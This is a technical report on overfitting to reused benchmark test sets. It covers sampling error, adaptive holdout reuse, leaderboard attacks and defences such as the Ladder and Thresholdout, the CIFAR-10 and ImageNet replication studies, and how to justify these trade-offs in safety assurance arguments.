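# Overfitting to Benchmark Test Data, Loss of Generalisation, and How to Justify the Balance in an Assurance Argument

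## Test scores, generalisation and assurance arguments

Overfitting happens when a machine-learning model fits the particular examples its developers used more closely than it fits the general pattern behind them. Developers usually check for it by scoring the model on a test set, which contains examples they left out of training. The check becomes less reliable when they reuse the same test set many times, because their choices begin to fit the quirks of that set. A model can then score well on the test and still do worse on new inputs. Sometimes developers can see this conflict and must choose between a higher test score and better performance on inputs unlike those in the test set. In driving, medicine or aviation, they must also persuade a regulator or customer that the choice was sound, usually with an assurance argument, which is a structured set of claims, reasons and evidence.

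### Learned components and their data

A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a detector that finds stop signs in a car's camera images. No programmer could write down what a stop sign looks like in every light and from every angle, and a single high-definition frame holds over six million numbers. So engineers collect pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), each an image with its correct label. They assume that some unknown function *f* produced the labels, and an optimisation procedure adjusts a second function *h* until it approximates *f* on those pairs. It may not approximate *f* on other images.

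Teams divide their data according to who may look at it, and when.

- Training data sets the model's internal parameters.
- Validation data guides the choices around training, such as the type of model and the hyperparameters (settings like the learning rate). Training and validation data together make up the development data.
- Internal test data stays out of training. The development team uses it to assess and compare candidate models, and a poor result may send the team back for another cycle.
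- Verification data stays away from the development team altogether, and serves for an independent check once the team considers a model fit for release.

Paterson and colleagues want verification data to deliberately include more of the difficult but realistic cases than ordinary driving would supply. A lower score on this data does not prove overfitting, because the cases are harder.

In practice, people use the terms "validation" and "test" loosely. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, states that the accuracies in the book's own experiments are really validation accuracies. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) points out that the published code for several well-known image models prints "test" beside a score from the validation split. It is safer to ask who saw the data, and before which decisions,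 than to rely on the label.

### Two kinds of overfitting

The textbook explains overfitting to training data with two students. One memorises the answers to past exam papers, while the other learns the patterns and gets 90% right. If the exam repeats old questions, the first student scores 100%. If the questions are new, she may be unable to answer them, while the second student still scores 90%.

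Large neural networks can memorise and generalise at once, so a perfect training score is little evidence of generalisation. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, describe a network with about 1.6 million parameters trained on 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. It made no errors on the training images and still classified about 86% of the test images correctly, even without the usual measures against overfitting. When experimenters replaced the training labels with random ones, a standard network still reached zero training loss, but its test accuracy fell to 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes, so only held-out data distinguished the two cases.

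A developer can overfit to a test set even if the model never trains on it, by trying changes and keeping those that raise the test score. Some of these gains are real, but others reflect quirks of the particular test items. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) warned in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that repeated, adaptive use of a holdout set can easily lead to overfitting to it. This is harder to notice than memorisation of training examples, which held-out data exposes. In the words of the Dive into Deep Learning chapter, "if we overfit the test data, how would we ever know?" The developer can check for it using further data that played no part in choosing the changes.

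### What generalisation means

Generalisation is performance on inputs that developers did not use in building the model. Hardt and Recht define the generalisation gap of a predictor *f* with respect to a dataset *S* as

Δ(*f*) = R[*f*] − R_S[*f*],

where R[*f*] is the average loss over the whole population and R_S[*f*] the average loss on *S*, normally the training data. If loss simply counts errors, a detector that errs on 1% of its training images and on 5% of all images has a gap of four points. A small gap is no merit in itself: a detector with error rates of 20% and 21% has a gap of one point and is much the worse detector. The literature also uses the phrase differently. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, reserve it for the random sampling error of a new test set, so a reader cannot compare "generalisation gaps" across papers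 without checking the definition.

All of this assumes that old and new inputs come from the same source, which is called in-distribution generalisation. Out-of-distribution generalisation concerns inputs of a different kind, and the difference is called distribution shift. In the stop-sign example, the images come from German roads and a different camera from the car's, while the car will drive in the United Kingdom. A good score on more German images would not show how well the system will perform on British roads unless somebody can argue that the two sets of roads are alike in the ways that affect its performance.

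Developers have four main ways to measure generalisation:

- A fresh sample means new items of the same kind as the test set, which no one has used for any decision.
- Held-out sites or conditions are whole hospitals, cities or types of weather that the developers exclude from development and then test on.
- Worst-condition performance is the score in whichever condition the model handles least well, in place of an average over all of them.
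- A statistical bound is a formula that, under stated assumptions, limits how far the true error can exceed the measured one at a chosen level of confidence.

### How precise one score is

Even a test set that developers use only once gives an estimate. Suppose a detector gets 1,900 of 2,000 test images right, a score of 95%. Each image is a right-or-wrong outcome with variance *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the accuracy. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between such a score and the true accuracy, is

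√(0.95 × 0.05 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0049,

or 0.49 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side gives the 95% interval, which is about plus or minus 1 point, so from 94% to 96%. Recht and colleagues had a real case of nearly this size. They collected 2,000 new images to match CIFAR-10, and the best model scored 95.5% on them, with an interval from 94.5% to 96.4%.

Halving the interval takes four times as many images. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* gives 10,000 as the number of items needed for the same plus or minus 1 point, because it assumes the worst case, an accuracy of 50%, where the variance is largest.

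The calculation rests on two assumptions that can easily fail. One is that the test items are independent. A car's camera films the same stop sign many times as the car approaches, so 2,000 frames might show only 100 signs, with twenty frames of each. If the detector gets either all twenty frames of a sign right or all twenty wrong, the sample is in effect 100 items. The standard error then rises to about 2.2 points, and the interval widens to more than 4 points either side.

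The other assumption is that the developers chose the model without seeing the test items. This holds for the first model a team scores, but not for a second model that the team designed after seeing how the first one did, and the formula does not account for this. Collecting more items of the same kind reduces the random error, but it restores independence only if the team scores the finished model on the new items alone.

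### Inflated scores, mistaken selections and real trade-offs

People use "overfitting to the benchmark" for at least three different things. The numbers in the following examples are invented.

A test score is inflated when it is higher than the model's true performance on fresh data of the same kind. Suppose a team trains ten copies of a detector that differ only in their random starting values. All ten have a true accuracy of 95%, but the team reports the highest test score, 95.7%, which one copy reached by chance. Reporting that score doesn't make the detector less accurate, but the figure the customer receives is 0.7 percentage points too high.

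In a mistaken selection, the team chooses the less accurate model. Detector A has a true accuracy of 95.4% and detector B of 95.0%, but on these 2,000 images B gets 1,912 right and A only 1,903. The team therefore releases B, even though its true accuracy is 0.4 points lower.

A real trade-off persists however much the model is tested. For example, retraining a detector on more clear-weather images might raise its score from 95% to 97% on clear days and lower it from 90% to 82% in fog. If fresh images of both kinds confirm both changes, the trade-off is real, and the team has to decide how much performance in fog matters.

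| Effect | Evidence that would show it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated score | One scoring of the chosen model on a fresh sample of the same kind | Correct the reported score; the model can stay if it still meets its requirement |
| Mistaken selection | Both candidates on the same fresh sample, large enough to tell them apart | Choose again, with more test data |
| Real trade-off | Separate scores for each condition, on fresh data | Decide by the conditions of use and record the reasons, or change the training to ease the conflict |

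A fresh sample of clear-weather images would expose the inflated score but miss the loss in fog entirely. The first two effects can also occur separately. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks and compared tuning on the test set with tuning on separate validation data. They found inflation on every task, mostly small compared with the ordinary variation between runs, but the ranking of the models hardly changed when all of them were tuned the same way. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems on why benchmarks have worked, similarly reports that in the image-recognition era rankings carried over from one dataset to another to a surprising degree, but absolute accuracies did not.

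That is reassuring for a researcher who wants to know which method is better. It helps much less with a safety requirement, which normally sets a threshold on the score itself, because the best of ten detectors can still fall short of that threshold.

### The parts of an assurance argument

A safety case is an assurance argument about safety. Paterson and colleagues, whose AMLAS method guides developers through building one for a learned component, write theirs in a standard graphical notation. At the top stands a claim, for instance that the component meets its safety requirements. A strategy explains how that claim breaks down into smaller ones. The context fixes what the claim is about, including the operating domain, which is the set of conditions under which the component has to work. Assumptions are statements that the argument takes as true without proving them. At the bottom is the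 evidence, such as test results and development records. For the stop-sign detector a very short version could read:

1. Claim: on UK roads, in the listed weather and lighting, the detector finds a stop sign in at least 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it.
2. Strategy: show this for each listed condition separately, on the assumption that the list leaves out no condition that matters.
3. Evidence: the detector's score in each condition on verification data that its developers never saw.

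The context here is the phrase about roads, weather and lighting. The third line relies on verification data because an inflated score would undermine it. If the team mistakenly selects the worse of two detectors, all three lines might still hold, since that detector may still meet the requirement. The mistake affects a further claim, that the team chose well among its candidates. The evidence for that claim belongs in the model development log, which records development decisions and the reasons for them. If there is a real trade-off, the dispute is instead about the first two lines. A detector that is weak in dense fog may satisfy the claim if someone can show that the car will never drive in dense fog.

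Sampling error limits what the third line can support. A score of exactly 95% on 2,000 independent frames has an interval from 94% to 96%, so it cannot establish an accuracy of at least 95%. The detector would have to score about 96% before the lower end of its interval was above 95%, and if that score were inflated by one point, the margin would be gone.

Testing each combination of conditions separately requires much more data. Paterson and colleagues list four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. These give 1,728 combinations, although not all of them could occur, and 2,000 images would provide little more than one per combination. They propose adding images at the extremes of each range, along with combinations known to be difficult for human drivers or earlier automated systems, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and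 low light.

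## How repeated use of one test set inflates a score

A team that scores 100 models on the same 2,000 images and reports the best result will usually report too high a score, even if it measured each model correctly. The excess is modest if the team chose all the models in advance, but can be much larger if it designs new models in response to earlier scores.

### The best of many scores

Suppose all 100 models are stop-sign detectors with a true accuracy of 95%. Each score varies by chance, with a standard error of 0.49 percentage points, and the team picks the model with the highest score. If the errors are independent, the highest score will on average be about 2.5 standard errors, or 1.2 points, above the true accuracy, so the team can expect to report about 96.2%.

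Detectors from one team rarely have independent errors. They learn from the same images and tend to fail on the same difficult ones, so a test set with few difficult images raises all their scores together. This shared increase does not help one detector outscore another. If the correlation between the errors is ρ, the spread of errors between detectors is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the errors were independent. At ρ = 0.9 the factor is 0.32, and the excess from picking the best of 100 detectors falls to about 0.4 points.

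| Models compared | Expected excess, independent errors | Expected excess, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 points | 0.24 points |
| 100 | 1.2 points | 0.39 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 0.50 points |
| 10,000 | 1.9 points | 0.59 points |

A thousand times as many models makes the excess only two and a half times as large. A standard bound explains why. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, state it for *k* models that someone fixed before seeing the *n* test items. The probability that any of the *k* scores misses its true value by more than ε is at most

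2*k* · exp(−2ε²*n*).

Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives √(ln(40*k*) / (2*n*)). With 2,000 items, ε is 3.0 percentage points for one model, 4.6 for 100 and 5.7 for 10,000. These figures are larger than those in the table because the bound holds at any level of accuracy and limits the largest error among all the models, whereas the table gives the winner's average excess. The bound depends on *k* only through its logarithm, so a team that doubles its test set can roughly square the number of models it compares without weakening the guarantee.

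### Choosing each model after seeing earlier scores

Developers seldom fix their list in advance, because each score influences what they try next. Blum and Hardt write the model in round *t* as

*f*ₜ = A(*f*₁, R₁, …, *f*ₜ₋₁, Rₜ₋₁),

where R₁, R₂ and so on are the scores so far and A stands for whatever the analyst does with them. Those scores depend on the particular test items. So does every model designed in response to them, and the bound for a fixed list no longer applies.

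The guarantee weakens when test results influence which models the developer builds. If the developer learns only whether each new model beat the previous best, there is one possible first model, two possible second models, four possible third models, and 2ᵏ − 1 in all over *k* rounds. The developer will build only *k* of them, but which ones depends on the test items, so the guarantee has to cover all of them. The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of models, so replacing *k* with 2ᵏ makes the possible error grow as √(*k*/*n*) for *n* test items, compared with √(log(*k*)/*n*) for a fixed list of models. For 100 rounds on 2,000 items, the possible error rises from 4.6 to 13.5 percentage points.

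*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) describes the change as an exponential loss in *k*, so doubling the test set now allows only twice as many models.

### An attack on a leaderboard

An upper limit on the error does not prove that anyone could reach it. Blum and Hardt showed that someone could, using the scoring system of Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. Participants there submit lists of predicted labels for a test set whose true labels are secret. A public leaderboard shows each submission's score on part of the test set, and the rest decides the final ranking. If every label is 0 or 1, a participant can climb the public leaderboard without looking at the data at all:

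1. Write *k* lists of random labels.
2. Submit each list and note its score.
3. Throw away the lists that scored below 50%.
4. For each test item, take the majority vote of the remaining lists, and submit the result.

A random list gets about half the labels right, but rarely exactly half. On a leaderboard with 4,000 labels, the lists kept at the third step are right about 50.6% of the time. Each agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these slight agreements while the rest of the randomness largely cancels out. After 400 submissions, about 200 lists are kept, and a normal approximation puts their combined vote at about 57% on the public leaderboard, though its true accuracy is still 50%. The gain grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), the same rate as the upper limit. Only the last submission depends on earlier scores, so a single informed choice after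 many uninformed ones is enough to inflate the score this much.

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 were used for the leaderboard. As submissions accumulated, the leaderboard score moved steadily away from the score on the other 8,000 labels, which stayed near 50%. Kaggle's rounding of scores to five decimal places gave no protection. To interfere with the attack, rounding would have to be about as coarse as 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of leaderboard labels. Here that is 1.6 percentage points.

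They proposed the Ladder, a leaderboard that releases less information. It shows a participant a new score only if that score beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. A score between 0 and 1 can improve by a fixed margin only a limited number of times, so the participant learns almost nothing from most submissions and the tree of possible models stays small. Whatever the participant does, the error of the displayed best score grows no faster than (log(*k*)/*n*)^(1/3). A second version adjusts the margin to the standard error of the difference between two submissions. This version's error stayed within that expected from *k* random lists, even against a form of the attack adapted to it.

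Blum and Hardt also reran a real Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 1,785 submissions, and the Ladder produced nearly the same rankings as Kaggle's own system. This shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest participants. The contest had seen little overfitting, however, so the rerun is not evidence that they needed the Ladder.

Later work found ways round this defence. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) reports that a participant can still carry out the attack by opening a new account for every submission. It also calculates that guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 would take about a million labels, although no known attack does as much damage as that calculation allows. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attacker who tests one input variable at a time and keeps each one that makes the score jump. In its experiment, the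 attacker collected ten variables that matched scrambled labels by chance. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) presents a modified version of the voting attack and reports that random noise with a standard deviation of 3/√*n* mostly neutralises the vote. With *n* = 4,000 labels, that is 4.7 percentage points of noise, which would hide most of the differences a developer wants to see.

### A test set that developers can reuse

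These attackers want a high score and don't care about the model. Dwork and colleagues studied an analyst who follows an ordinary procedure in good faith. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples (internal test data, in this report's terms), each with 10,000 attributes of random noise. A coin toss decided every label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

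The analyst measures how strongly each attribute correlates with the label on the training data and on the holdout data. She keeps an attribute only if both correlations have the same sign and both are larger than one standard deviation of chance variation. Of these, she takes the 500 with the strongest training correlations and has them vote on the label. Over 100 repetitions, the resulting classifier averaged above 63% accuracy on both the training and holdout data, but only 50% on fresh data. A developer who compared the training and holdout scores, the usual check for overfitting, would have found no gap.

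Dwork and colleagues note that cross-validation would not have helped. It divides the data into parts and tests on each part in turn, but the same data would still have been used both to choose the attributes and to judge the classifier.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, is a program that stands between the analyst and the holdout data. Someone sets a tolerance T, a noise level and a budget B. For each question, such as "how accurate is this model?", the program does the following:

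1. If the budget has run out, it refuses to answer.
2. It computes the answer on the training data and on the holdout data.
3. It compares the difference between the two with T, after adding a little random noise to T.
4. If the difference is below that limit, it returns the training answer.
5. If the difference is above the limit, it returns the holdout answer with some noise added, deducts one from the budget, and draws fresh noise for the limit.

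If the tolerance is 4 points and we ignore the noise, the program returns 97% for a detector that scores 97% on the training data and 95% on the holdout data. The analyst learns only that the two scores roughly agree. For a detector that scores 99% on the training data and 93% on the holdout data, the program returns 93% and uses some of the budget. The method borrows from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics that barely depend on any one person's record. Here the answers barely depend on any one holdout item, so the analyst cannot fit her models to the quirks of those items. The number of questions she can ask grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them use any of the budget.

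In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting the holdout data. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes were weakly predictive of the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier with Thresholdout.

Thresholdout's answers can be wrong by as much as the tolerance, which was 4 points in these experiments, so it is poorly suited to choosing between detectors half a point apart. A large neural network that has memorised its training images will also score close to 100% on them, so its training and test scores will differ by more than the tolerance on almost every question, which will use up the budget. The proof allows the first estimate to come from other data, such as a separate validation set, which avoids this problem.

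Sample size is the greatest obstacle to using the guarantee in an assurance argument. The theorem's constants require a holdout set of about 86 million items to keep the error to at most 4 points over 100 questions, with a budget of ten and a 5% chance of failure. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those constants for direct use. They ran their experiments with looser settings and a different kind of noise, so the formal guarantee does not cover their result with 10,000 items, though that result is evidence that the method can work.

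### How much ordinary tuning inflates a score

Ordinary development seems to inflate test scores far less than the worst case allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. One explanation, which *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) develops, is that models built for the same benchmark make similar predictions, like the detectors with correlated errors above.

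Competition results mix the effects of many choices by many people. Fregonara and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, isolated one search. Each of their runs began with a new random division of a dataset into training, validation and test data. They drew 30 random hyperparameter configurations, trained a model with each, and scored all 30 models on both the validation and the test data. They then picked one winner by validation score and another by test score, and defined the gap as

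Δ = A(λ_test, D_test) − A(λ_val, D_test).

Here A is accuracy, D_test is the test data, and λ_test and λ_val are the two winning configurations. The gap is the extra test score a developer gains by tuning on the test data. Repeating this 30 times for each of eight model designs on each of five benchmarks produced the 36,000 models.

| Benchmark | Approximate test items per run | Average gap, by model design | Runs with no gap |
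|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 points | 48% |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digit signals) | 736 | 0.72 to 1.56 points | 41% |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 1,763 | 0.20 to 0.85 points | 20% |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 750 | 0.99 to 1.58 points | 13% |
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 509 | 1.26 to 2.81 points | 26% |

The size of the test set explains much of the difference between benchmarks. The standard error is 0.23 points for a model with 94% accuracy on 11,040 CIFAR-10 photographs, and 1.34 points for one with 84% accuracy on 750 MRPC sentence pairs. If all 30 models in a run were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would exceed the true accuracy by about two standard errors, or 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 on MRPC. The average gaps were 0.12 and 1.3 points. When there was no gap, the same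 configuration had nearly always scored highest on both the validation and test data. If one configuration is clearly better than the other 29, it scores highest on both sets, so tuning on the test data gains nothing.

Fregonara and colleagues report a statistically significant gap for all 40 combinations of design and benchmark. The sizes of the gaps in the table are more informative than their significance, because the winner on the test data cannot score lower on that data than any other model in the same run. The gap is therefore never negative, and a few positive runs are enough to make it significant.

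They also checked whether the gains carried over to CIFAR-10.1, the set of 2,000 newer photographs that Recht and colleagues collected. The configurations chosen by validation score averaged 86.16% on this set, and those chosen by test score averaged 86.12%. Choosing by test score had therefore inflated the original test scores without making the models better or noticeably worse. Choosing by CIFAR-10.1 score gave 86.55%, so reusing the new test set in the same way would have inflated its scores too.

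The eight designs ranked in the same order under both ways of tuning on three of the five benchmarks. On each of the other two, one pair of adjacent designs swapped ranks, but the two were too close to tell apart. Fregonara and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should feel free to tune on test data as long as they report it openly. They point out that the practice is common and that treating it as fraud gives people a reason to hide it.

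There is a strong case for openly reporting how models were tuned, partly because rankings are reliable only if everyone tunes in the same way. On MRPC, the best design scored 86.23% when tuned on validation data, and the runner-up scored 85.96%. If the runner-up's developers alone had tuned on the test data, they would have reported 87.13% and taken first place. Readers could not have detected the problem without knowing how each team had tuned its model.

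The case for treating the practice as harmless is weaker, and Fregonara and colleagues give most of the reasons. Their random search never uses one result to choose the next configuration, so it avoids the feedback that makes the worst case so bad. The search budget of 30 configurations is small, although a repeat with 100 on MNIST-1D changed little. Most importantly, each gap measures the effect of a single search. A product team may run dozens of searches on the same test images over several years, changing the data and the model design in between, and the experiment does not measure how inflation accumulates across those searches.

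### When tuning selects a worse model

An inflated score leaves open whether the search also chose badly. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, separate the two questions. Their term for the difference between a winner's true error and its validation error is meta-overfitting, which corresponds to an inflated score. They define overtuning by looking back over the successive leaders of a search. If λ*ₜ is the leading configuration at step *t*, overtuning is

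test(λ*ₜ) − min test(λ*ₛ), over all steps *s* up to *t*,

where "test" means true error. It is positive when an earlier leader was truly better than the present one, which makes it a form of mistaken selection.

Relative overtuning is the true performance a search has lost since its best leader, divided by the largest true improvement that any leader achieved over the starting configuration. Suppose a search starts at a true error of 10%, reaches a configuration with 8%, and then replaces it with one that has a better validation score but a true error of 8.5%. The search has lost 0.5 of the 2 percentage points it gained, so its relative overtuning is 0.25. A value of 1 means the search has lost its entire gain.

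Schneider and colleagues reanalysed the published records of seven collections of tuning experiments. About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning, but about 10% showed severe overtuning, with a value above 1, which means the developer would have done better to keep the first configuration. These percentages exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning improved the true result by less than 0.001, because dividing by such a small number gives meaningless values. Severe cases are therefore about 6% of all runs. The collections differed widely. One showed almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half the runs showed some and over 15% showed severe overtuning.

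In an analysis of 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each, longer searches raised the odds of overtuning, though the increase levelled off. Using 5,000 examples instead of 500 cut the odds roughly in half. Repeating five-fold cross-validation five times, instead of using a single validation split, cut them by nearly 40% but required training many more models.

In a smaller comparison, two search methods that learn from earlier results made some overtuning slightly more likely than random search did, but reduced its typical size by about a quarter. Feedback from earlier results makes the worst case possible in theory, but it also helps a search find configurations that are truly better. In these experiments, the second effect seems to have been at least as important.

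Their results also show that a procedure can inflate the winning score more and still select a better configuration. In searches that scored each configuration on a single validation split, using a measure that runs from 0 to 1, drawing a new split for every configuration instead of reusing one raised the inflation of the winning score by about 0.055. It also brought the winner's true performance about 0.006 closer to that of the best configuration tried. The higher inflation is expected, because new splits make the errors in the configurations' scores less correlated. A developer who compared the two procedures by the gap between validation and test scores would have preferred reusing one split, even though it selected worse configurations.

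### When the safety margin is smaller than the inflation

A detector that appears to pass a safety threshold by 0.3 points has failed if its score is half a point too high. The Delft gaps were mostly smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, but they still matter, because that variation averages out over repeated runs and the upward bias from choosing the highest score does not.

Suppose the requirement is an accuracy of 95%, and all 100 of a team's detectors have a true accuracy of 94.8%, so none meets it. To allow for sampling error, an assessor asks for a score of at least 96% on 2,000 images. A single detector would reach that score less than 1% of the time. The best of the 100 would reach it about half the time if their errors were independent, and about 5% of the time if their errors had a correlation of 0.9. An assessor who sees only the winning score and its interval cannot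 tell which of these cases produced it.

If the team fixed its 100 candidates in advance, the assessor can allow for the number of comparisons. An interval that holds for all 100 extends 3.5 standard errors either side instead of 1.96, which raises the pass mark from about 95.9% to about 96.5%. This correction is larger than necessary when the candidates' errors are correlated, but it does not cover candidates that the team designed after seeing earlier scores on the same images. The simplest remedy for those is to choose one detector and score it once on verification data. The ordinary interval then applies, however many models the team tried.

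The difficulty returns if the detector fails and the team submits an improved version. The harm depends on what the team learned from the earlier test. If it receives exact scores, the number of possible next models multiplies at every attempt, as in the tree described above. If it is told only "fail", there is just one possible next model after each failure, and testing stops at the first pass. Five attempts then need no more than the correction for five models fixed in advance, which puts the pass mark at about 96.1%. Dwork and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind for SparseValidate, a method that gives yes-or-no answers and limits how many can be "yes".

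An assessor can apply these corrections only if the model development log records how many candidates the team scored on each dataset, including those it abandoned, and whether the developers saw the scores or only a verdict.

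## New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The Delft experiment measured how a single search affects a score. The best evidence on the effect of years of tuning comes from two public image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and its 50,000 validation images serve as its test set because researchers usually report accuracy on them. Researchers had competed on both collections for almost ten years when a group based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, built new test sets and ran published models on them.

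### How the group rebuilt the test sets

*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) describes a new test set of about 2,000 images drawn from the source of CIFAR-10, a library of 80 million small pictures filed under search keywords. The researchers traced the CIFAR-10 images to their keywords and drew new pictures from the same keywords in the same proportions. The proportions matter because the most common keyword in the airplane class is "stealth bomber", so a set full of airliners would have been a different test. One researcher picked about 9,000 candidates under the original labelling instructions, and a second removed any that were unclear. The group also removed near-duplicates of existing CIFAR-10 images and ran no classifier on the new set until it was complete.

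For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues collected photographs uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the original images. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to look at grids of 48 images and select those that showed a named object. The share of workers who select an image is its selection frequency. The grids also contained original ImageNet images, so they could estimate selection frequencies for both old and new images. They then chose ten new images per class, 10,000 in all, so that the frequencies matched those of the originals.

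Every model scored lower on the new images.

| Test set | Model | Original score | New score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110, a standard network | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 points |
| ImageNet | Best model tested | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |
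| ImageNet | ResNet-152, a standard network | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 points |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, from 2012 | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |

Across all the models, the drops ran from about 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and from 11 to 14 on ImageNet, far more than the sampling error of 1 point or so. Yet the models stayed in almost the same order, and a straight line predicts the new score (in per cent) closely from the old one:

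- CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7
- ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

On CIFAR-10, the fitted line predicts about 84.5% accuracy on the new images for a model that scores 93% on the old ones, and about 91.2% for a model that scores 97%. A 4-point gap between models on the old images therefore becomes a gap of nearly 7 points on the new ones.

### What a slope above one shows

Recht and colleagues write the difference between a model's error rates on the two test sets as a sum:

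L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

L is an error rate, S and S′ are the old and new test sets, and D and D′ are the populations of images they were drawn from. The first bracket is test-set overfitting. The second is the effect of any difference between the two populations, and the third is the sampling error of the new set, which is too small to explain the drops.

Comparing many models can help separate overfitting from a change in the images, which one model's scores cannot do. Later models followed more rounds of tuning on the same test images, so if tuning had caused the drops, those models should have lost the most. Suppose half of every gain on the old images came from fitting their quirks. A 4-point gain on the old images would then mean a 2-point gain on the new ones, and a line plotting new accuracy against old would have a slope of 0.5. Recht and colleagues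 found slopes above one for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so they concluded that the new images were harder and that overfitting was an unlikely cause.

They acknowledge one gap in this argument. If tuning had made every model lose the same number of points, the slope would not show the loss.

The slope also depends on the scale. A model at 98% has only 2 points left to gain, so percentages squeeze the differences between good models together, and a harder test set spreads them out again. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which classifier *j* has a skill *s*ⱼ, and the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The accuracy of the classifier is then

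Φ((*s*ⱼ − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Applying the inverse of Φ to each score undoes the squeezing, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. If the new images are harder by a fixed amount and equally varied, every classifier should lose the same amount on this scale.

The CIFAR-10 models in the table lose 0.45, 0.47 and 0.45, which fits that pattern almost exactly. The slope of 1.69 is therefore roughly what a uniformly harder test set would produce, not a sign that newer models generalise unusually well. The evidence against overfitting is that the most heavily tuned models lost no more than the others. On ImageNet the losses are 0.36, 0.34 and 0.31. The best model loses slightly more than AlexNet, and the difference is equivalent to about 1.5 points of the best model's accuracy. Either a wider spread of difficulty in the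 new set or a little overfitting could produce this difference.

Recht and colleagues ruled out several other causes of the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10. About 800 of the original test images were near-duplicates of training images, which could explain at most 1 point of the drop. Retuning a standard network for the new images recovered only 0.6 points.

They also checked for overfitting more directly by mixing the original test images into the training data and holding out a fifth of the old training images in their place. Three models scored about as well on the held-out images as on the official test set. The strongest got between 97.2% and 97.4%, compared with 97.1% on the official set. If researchers had fitted their designs to quirks of the official test images, the scores should have fallen. This check doesn't require collecting comparable new images, but it is imperfect because developers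 may also have tuned on parts of the training data.

### Bias in the choice of new images

Recht and colleagues suspected that the drop on ImageNet came from how they had selected images, so they built two more test sets from the same Flickr pool. One used images that at least 70% of workers had selected, and average accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the original test set, compared with 11.8 points lower on the first new set. The other used the ten most frequently selected images in each class, and average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original. All three new sets contained correctly labelled photographs of the same 1,000 kinds of object, yet average accuracy differed by about 14 points between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring sets.

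*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed why the set with matching frequencies was harder than the original, when it should have been equally difficult. Recht and colleagues had estimated each frequency from only about ten workers. A mediocre photograph that 70% of all workers would select can, by chance, get nine votes out of ten. The Flickr pool held many mediocre photographs, so its candidates with nine votes included many lucky ones. ImageNet's creators had already filtered out their mediocre photographs, so an original image with nine votes was more likely to be clear. Matching on the noisy counts therefore let in harder images, even though the average frequencies appeared to agree.

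In a simplified version of the process, *n* workers judge each image. A share *n*/(*n* + *c*) of the new set then has the intended distribution, and the rest resembles the unfiltered pool. The constant *c* depends on the make-up of the pool. With *c* = 4, the value in their illustration, 29% of the set is effectively unfiltered with ten workers per image, and 9% with forty.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge every image in the new set and a sample of the originals. Recht and colleagues had measured average frequencies of 71% for the old images and 73% for the new ones. The fresh judgements gave 85.2% and 80.7%, so the new images were less recognisable. Differences in how the two teams recruited workers might explain why both figures were higher, but Engstrom and colleagues also found the bias in Recht and colleagues' data. When they repeated the matching with five judgements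 per image instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points.

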